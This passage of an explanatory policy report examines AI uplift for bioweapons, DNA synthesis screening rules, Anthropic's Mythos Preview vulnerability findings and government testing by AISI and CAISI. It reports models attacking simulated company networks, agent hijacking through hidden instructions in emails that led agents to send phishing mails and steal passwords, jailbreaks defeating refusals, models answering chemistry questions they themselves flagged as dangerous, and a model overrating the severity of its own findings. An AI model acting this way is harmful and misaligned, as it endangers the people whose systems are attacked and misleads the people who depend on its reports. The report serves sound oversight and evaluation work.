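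In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that help with some of the steps in making a weapon would leave the overall odds of success extremely low, because there are many steps and every one must succeed. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is about 0.8%.

The same arithmetic can also support the officials. Suppose a model raised the chance of success from 50% to 90% in three of the seven steps and did nothing for the other four. The overall chance would rise to about 4.6%, which is still low but nearly six times the original figure. That increase matters for an attack that could kill a great many people. Olvera's example also gives the attacker only one try at each step. The novices in the trial could try as often as they liked, and so could a patient attacker, unless the attacker ran out of money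 or somebody noticed.

Olvera's argument is stronger when it addresses what the trial left out. Hong and colleagues gave their participants an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and broke the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials, join the steps together, and produce and release something far more dangerous than the trial's virus. A model could help with the planning, but the attacker would still have to do the physical work or persuade others to do it.

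The reanalysis weakens the claim about tacit skill, because so many participants failed before their skill was tested. It does not affect the claim about materials. Current evidence suggests that 2025 models gave beginners modest help with parts of the work and that 2026 models probably give more, though nobody has measured how much more.

### How developers rate their own models

AI companies had to choose safeguards before the trial was finished. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do so, but applied the rating and the stronger safeguards that go with it as a precaution. Anthropic and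 Google also tightened their safeguards in 2025. According to the Hindustan Times, the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

The null result and the "High" rating are compatible because "could not rule out" involves a different burden of proof from the one in a trial. Hong and colleagues did not find enough evidence that AI helped. A cautious developer wants evidence that its model does not help, and the trial can't provide that because it would probably miss a doubling of the odds.

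Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes its tests of the model, that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2.

The trial has little bearing on that second judgement because it tested whether beginners could follow an established procedure. A novel weapon would more likely come from a team that already has experts and money. Such a team could recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so it might gain more from the same model than a novice would.

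Each company set its own thresholds and decided whether its models had crossed them. Developers have a commercial reason to avoid a high risk rating, because strict safeguards cost money and annoy customers such as biologists. But a developer can also advertise its model's power by warning about it. CAISI can test for these dangers under its voluntary agreements, but no federal rule requires anyone outside the company to confirm a rating. The classified test under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model.

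### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The government has gone further in controlling materials. Biologists routinely order synthetic DNA online, and a supplier can compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the supplier finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. This screening works the same way whether the customer took advice from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook, but it doesn't address chemical weapons.

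Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA on their own initiative. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that gene synthesis could be misused. Private developers produced screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s. Under Biden's 2023 AI order, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the framework made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, so funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that followed it. But the framework relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance.

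In May 2025, Trump told agencies to revise or replace the federal framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Two months later, his AI Action Plan recommended that institutions with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, with enforcement in place of voluntary assurances. It also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports mandatory rules, the final report of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, also addresses screening.

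The replacement policy came on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes its main provisions. Recipients of federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use NIST-verified software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

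The policy extends to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. NIST will attack the screening systems to find weaknesses, as red-teamers do with AI models. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

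The policy's greatest weakness is that it is enforced through federal funding, so it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal research grant, so the policy binds few of the people whom officials fear a model might help. It could still affect them indirectly if suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers decide to screen everyone. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening.

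Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, welcomed the policy but worried that buyers could evade the 50-nucleotide minimum by splitting their purchases among suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to the many benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers may offer to replace but don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

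AI may also make screening harder. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a database of known threats is less reliable when a model can redesign a sequence and preserve its dangerous function. Current screening is therefore better suited to the known weapons covered by Anthropic's CB-1 than to the novel ones covered by CB-2.

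### Bills to cover every customer

Gammack also wants Congress to make screening compulsory, because suppliers that skip it can win orders from those that screen. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in calling for the same requirement. They signed *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise. The AI companies could easily support the requirement because it would fall on the DNA manufacturers, who were asking for rules on their own industry.

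Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on January 29. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and order a review of gaps in the government's existing powers. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to combine the two bills early in the next Congress and include rules for every supplier and tests of whether screeners can recognise AI-designed sequences.

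The biotechnology commission's most recent bills would protect the industry but would not require anyone to screen orders. Senator Todd Young of Indiana, the commission's chair, and Hassan introduced two in September 2026 that would direct CISA to protect biotechnology facilities and genetic data from malicious actors, according to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

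Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if a US law made screening a condition of selling to American customers, foreign suppliers would have a commercial reason to adopt it without a treaty. That would narrow another gap Gronvall sees in the November policy, which is that it applies only within the United States. She also worries that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, a gap the law would not close. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also save lives in a natural pandemic.

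## Claude Mythos Preview and the alarm over AI hacking

Testers can measure a model's skill at hacking more directly than its ability to help with biological weapons, because they can safely let it attack a simulated computer network. Software makers can also check whether the flaws it finds are real. Much of the evidence on hacking dates from spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public.

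A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker make the program do something its owner does not want. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview and claimed that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general ability to write code and reason about it. If that is right, any developer who builds a model that is good enough at programming will also have built one that can hack.

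Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated testing tools had run that line five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Developers had fixed these OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time of the announcement.

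Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

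### The simulated network attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested the model on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company's network. The attack requires 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. No model had done so before. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Much of that lead comes from the three complete attacks, since the other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps.

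In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three in April. With so few attempts, luck alone could explain the rise. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version had failed to finish it at all. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, although the April version had got stuck before reaching that equipment, in an ordinary computer network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the April result on The Last Ones, so Anthropic's lead was brief.

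The ranges are easier to attack than many real networks because they have no active defenders, lack common security software, and don't penalize the model for setting off an alarm. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the tests don't show how it would get in or whether it would attack without being asked. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside.

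If active defenders had a 5% chance of catching the attacker at each of the 32 steps, only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would reach the end. A criminal who attacked many companies at once might accept those odds, and plenty of organisations have no one watching their networks. The tests may also understate the model's ability, because AISI limited how much text the model could process and its results were still improving at that limit.

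AISI also tracks progress by the length of the cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would take. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Models that could handle one-hour tasks would, a year later, handle tasks of nearly three hours at the first rate and nearly six hours at the second.

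Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether their results are an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few people on them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. The 4.7-month estimate is more robust, because leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI does not offer it as a forecast.

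### Thousands of reported flaws and few repairs

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Outsiders could check few of these figures because publishing the details would have shown attackers where to look.

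Anthropic published more about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the high or critical rating. More than a third of the reviewed findings were false or less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic estimated from this sample that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed as high or critical.

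The totals grew over the next five months. The May count of reports and repairs comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November count comes from the dashboard Anthropic (2026) maintains.

| Open-source findings, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
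| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |

Most of the gap between the first row and the others comes from the work people have to do on each possible vulnerability, which starts as only a crash or a hypothesis. Someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 as real, or 94.2%. The other 31,590 were neither confirmed nor refuted. The 94.2% may not apply to them, because Anthropic sends the most serious findings for review first.

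According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the flaws counted as "real" also include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix, for example because no attacker could normally reach the affected code. The firms did not review 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before they went to maintainers, so some of those may be false.

Repairs take longer still. Many maintainers of open-source projects are volunteers, and they were already flooded with poor AI-generated reports from other people. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can repair their own code faster. Customers using a different Claude model repaired over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software in three weeks.

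Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has been counting the repairs and is more sceptical. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, 15 more than in September. Over the same period, the number of repairs on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629. The ledger may lag behind the dashboard, but outsiders cannot verify most of the repairs that Anthropic claims.

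Garrity's evidence on severity is more damaging. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that, among findings with both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers might play down flaws in their own work, but they also have better information than a model about how people use their software.

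In October Anthropic introduced a service that sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had received 45 reports by November 6, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited assessment. Security researchers have examined curl unusually closely, so most other projects probably have more vulnerabilities left to find. But Stenberg had to do the checking that Anthropic's reviewers would otherwise have done.

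### Whether the alarm was overdone

Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust claims it would not document.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supports him. Serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners a lot of free computing, and earlier models might have found as much with the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a whole operating system for it, so AISLE's result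 does not show that the small models match Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's first search of curl, whose developers had already used other AI scanners, produced one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who thought the two models equal had relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, and others on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

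Anthropic therefore had good evidence that its model was dangerous, but weaker evidence for the claim that attracted the most attention, the number of flaws. The ability to write exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people from investigating false alarms. But attackers need exploits more than defenders do, because a defender can fix a flaw without exploiting it.

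Garrity offers another reason for calm. He traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. This is reassuring about the damage so far, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous the flaws were, because few would be exploited if the project succeeded in its purpose of having them repaired before anyone used them.

### Who reaches a flaw first

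Hacking is a dual-use skill, useful for both defense and attack. A defender and a criminal can ask a model to find flaws in the same code. If the defender finds a flaw first, writes a repair and persuades users to install it, the flaw becomes useless to the criminal. But a criminal who finds the flaw first, or whose targets are slow to install the repair, can break in.

Defenders have several advantages. They can search their own private code and check new software before releasing it, and one repair can protect millions of users. Anthropic argues that important code will eventually contain far fewer flaws, and Mozilla has suggested that AI could end flaws that attackers find before developers do. This is plausible for software with well-funded developers and automatic updates.

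Attackers need only one way in, while defenders have to make repairs without interrupting work such as a hospital's. Repairs also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the developer changed, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. A model that writes exploits quickly leaves those users less time to update. However much the model helps Google or Microsoft, the people most exposed are those with old equipment, few technical staff or machines they cannot easily switch off.

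Security researchers usually report a vulnerability privately and publish the details after a deadline, which gives the developer time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* cut the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws reported from January 2027, because when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

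If there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker independently finds a flaw Anthropic has reported, the chance is about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30 days. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the figures are about 9% and 3%, so a shorter deadline would do less good, and publishing an unrepaired flaw after 30 days might endanger more people than waiting. Anthropic reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising but has not given a figure. It allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

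Google's security researchers are also shortening their disclosure deadline, but more slowly, from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Google also found an exposed server containing an attacker's software for researching and weaponizing vulnerabilities. Earlier in the year, it had confirmed the first exploit developed with AI that attackers used against a previously unknown flaw, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

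A head start for defenders lasts only until attackers can get a similar model. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. Opus 4.6 was much weaker than Mythos Preview, but in August Z.ai said that its newer model, GLM-5.3, was so capable at hacking that it would withhold the model's parameters for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take about two weeks to repair on average, so that delay leaves users no time to install the repair.

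Critics of restricted access use the same facts against Anthropic. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers can now run capable agents unobserved while most defenders cannot use the best model. He expects criminals to sell access to open-weight models as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. His complaint is strongest for smaller security firms and hospitals, which were not among the first partners. But it does not show that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, because attackers would have gained the stronger model too, and the maintainers could not keep up with the flaws already reported to them.

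Anthropic widened access in stages, each of which helped more defenders but also gave the company more people to vet. It added about 150 organisations in June. In August it began offering business customers scans by Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, giving them the findings without direct use of the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

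### Washington's response and GPT-6 Astra

At the launch in April, Anthropic said it was discussing Mythos Preview's capabilities in attack and defence with US officials. It presented the model as a national security matter and a reason for the United States to keep its lead in AI. This framing suited an administration that wanted both dominance and security, as well as Anthropic's commercial interests as a seller of AI models.

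CAISI's new testing agreements and the press reports of a possible mandatory review both came within a month of the launch. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, said the company had worked closely with the US government for several weeks before adding the new organisations. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day.

The Treasury Department's clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities follows naturally from the spring's events, since JPMorganChase was already a partner in Project Glasswing. But judging by the project's figures, sharing more reports will achieve little if nobody has time to act on them. A clearinghouse would do more good if it removed duplicate reports, decided which flaws were urgent and found people to fix them.

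OpenAI reached a similar point a few months after Anthropic. Its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, rate models by the harm they could enable. The 2025 version reserves the "Critical" cyber level for a model that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability, the level below Critical, in February 2026. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first Critical model.

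OpenAI released Astra anyway, starting with selected organisations on September 3 and planning to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received the full capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen that access through its Daybreak programme for defenders. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, whereas OpenAI relied on safeguards to limit what the public could do with Astra. OpenAI's approach could let more people use the model for ordinary work, but a jailbreak that bypassed the refusals could give an attacker capabilities that OpenAI itself had rated Critical.

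## Government testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

OpenAI and Anthropic made their own decisions that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, respectively. A government that wants to check such judgements needs its own testers and access to the models. In the United States, this is mainly the responsibility of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it has no power to make developers provide their models and receives only about $10 million a year.

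### The agreements with developers

CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that let the institute receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute would also do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to them.

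On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says CAISI had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. The 2024 announcement was mostly about safety research, while the 2026 one put more weight on national security and international competition. The agreements still provide access to models before release, which matters most to testers.

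Developers have reason to take part because they get free testing from government experts, some of whom know classified information about weapons, and stay on good terms with a large customer. But a developer that expects a bad result could withhold its strongest version or offer access so late that CAISI has only a few days to test the model before the public can use it.

Meta was not among the five companies. CAISI also tests Chinese models, usually after their release, and it doesn't need the developer's help if a model is open-weight. To test GLM-5.2, the Chinese model whose hacking skills it compared with those of Opus 4.6, CAISI downloaded the parameters and ran the model on servers it rented.

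### How an evaluation works

Evaluators test American models in the version the developer provides, which NIST says often has reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to write an exploit, testers don't learn whether it is able to write one, and a criminal may later discover that it is by jailbreaking it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that testers switched off the developers' filters to measure the capabilities of the American models in the comparison, but left in place the refusals trained into the models. The capability scores may therefore be somewhat too low if a model refused tasks it could have done. The testers switched the filters back on to test how well the safeguards worked.

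CAISI's cyber tests range from short puzzles to long attacks. One set has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit in stages, from crashing the program to running any code on the victim's machine.

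CAISI uses a private set of sensitive biology questions to compare safeguards. Testers record how often a model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A long, confident and useless answer would therefore count against the safeguards as much as a correct one. This is a reasonable way to test refusals, but it provides little evidence about uplift.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built a chemistry test with CAISI and released it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale ran it on about 30 models. They typically got half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. They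 were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Experts from other agencies can take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. To judge a model's answer about a nuclear weapon, a tester may have to compare it with secret designs, and even the wording of the question could show an outsider which problems matter. The NSA's test under Executive Order 14409 is a separate process.

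After the tests, CAISI shares its findings with the developer, who can strengthen the safeguards, limit who gets the model or release it unchanged. The agreements are meant to encourage voluntary improvements, and CAISI cannot block a release.

The public sees much less. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. From September 2025 to July 2026, most of CAISI's detailed public evaluations were of Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. There is some reason for secrecy, since attackers could use a full report on an unreleased model to work out what to ask it. But voters and legislators can't judge whether the testing works without seeing the results.

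### The published evaluations of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the first results came out on September 30, 2025. CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates".

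The largest differences were in security. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email. Agents using the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents using the leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulated environment.

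A single benchmark can give a misleading picture of progress. In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. It scored 40.0% on one hacking benchmark, the same as the older DeepSeek V3.1. On another it scored 50.5%, almost 14 points more than DeepSeek. GPT-5 scored well above both models on both benchmarks.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, shows why governments might want their own tests. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, close to GPT-5. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick those where DeepSeek did badly. Two of the nine benchmarks were not public, which made it less likely that their questions had been in any model's training data.

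| Test, as reported by CAISI | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| School mathematics olympiad | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

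The combined score comes from item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students and exam questions. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model succeeds is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and rescales them so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of success. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek V4 therefore means that its odds of success on any given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time, and on one that DeepSeek solved 10% of the time, about 61%.

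This method assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model, which is only roughly true. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 at olympiad mathematics but was 14 points behind it on the hacking challenges. For an official worried about cyberattacks, the hacking results are therefore more useful than the eight-month average. They are still somewhat uncertain, because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% from a subset of the challenges.

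The DeepSeek evaluations also offer some evidence of CAISI's independence. In 2025, CAISI reported that a comparable American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best. In 2026, it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, although this finding did not support Lutnick's message.

In July 2026, CAISI and the British institute tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, between its launch and the planned release of its parameters. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it did not reach the last stage, running arbitrary code, for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it for 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop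 it from attempting the simulated attack or the exploits.

### What a few attempts can prove

Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. In British tests on the same simulated network, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts in April, and a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten in May. The 95% interval for three successes in ten, which is the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur in only about one in forty sets of ten attempts, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare.

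For six successes in ten, the interval is about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap substantially, so the newer version may have been no better at this attack. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is probably real. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the most successful closed model completed it seven times. Their intervals overlap slightly (about 0.3% to 45% and 35% to 93%). But if both models had a true success rate of 40%, a gap of six or more completions would appear only about 1% of the time.

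More attempts give a narrower interval. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would give about 21% to 40%, but the testing would cost ten times as much. One attempt at the simulated attack can use up to 100 million tokens, so testers rarely make hundreds of attempts.

Shorter tasks take fewer resources to run, so CAISI can use many more of them. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 hacking challenges, with a standard error of 2.9 points, or an interval of about 34% to 45%. On the same challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 57.2% to 40.7%, a gap far too large for chance to explain. Whether the two models were equally good at hacking therefore depends on the kind of hacking.

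Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a task would fail 30 times in a row about 4% of the time, so testers who see 30 straight failures can't rule out a rate near 10%. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. CAISI's private test of malicious cyber requests has just 30 questions, so a model that refused all of them might still comply with almost one such request in ten.

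A success is much stronger evidence than a failure, because one working exploit proves that the model can produce one under the test conditions, whereas no number of failures can prove that it can't. Pre-release testing is therefore better at finding dangers than at showing that a model is safe, and officials who want to certify a model as safe will have to decide how much remaining risk they accept.

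### How tests understate the danger

Weak prompting can make a model look less capable than it is. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that told the model to answer mathematics questions with an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without this prompt, which contained no mathematics, scores were 5–10% lower.

Test scores also depend on the software around a model. For tasks that need an agent, CAISI mostly uses a standard program in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Giving every model the same program makes comparisons fairer, but a program written for one model might get better results from it. CAISI says its scores on a popular programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, software and computing budgets. The state-linked hackers who built attack software around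 Claude Code had more reason than CAISI to get the best results from a single model.

Budgets also limit CAISI's tests. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens on the hacking challenges. Text the model wrote counted in full, and text it read counted for less. DeepSeek's listed price for a million tokens of output from V4 Pro was $3.48, so a criminal could easily afford to let the model work for longer. CAISI could also spend more on each task, but then it would have less money for other tasks and models.

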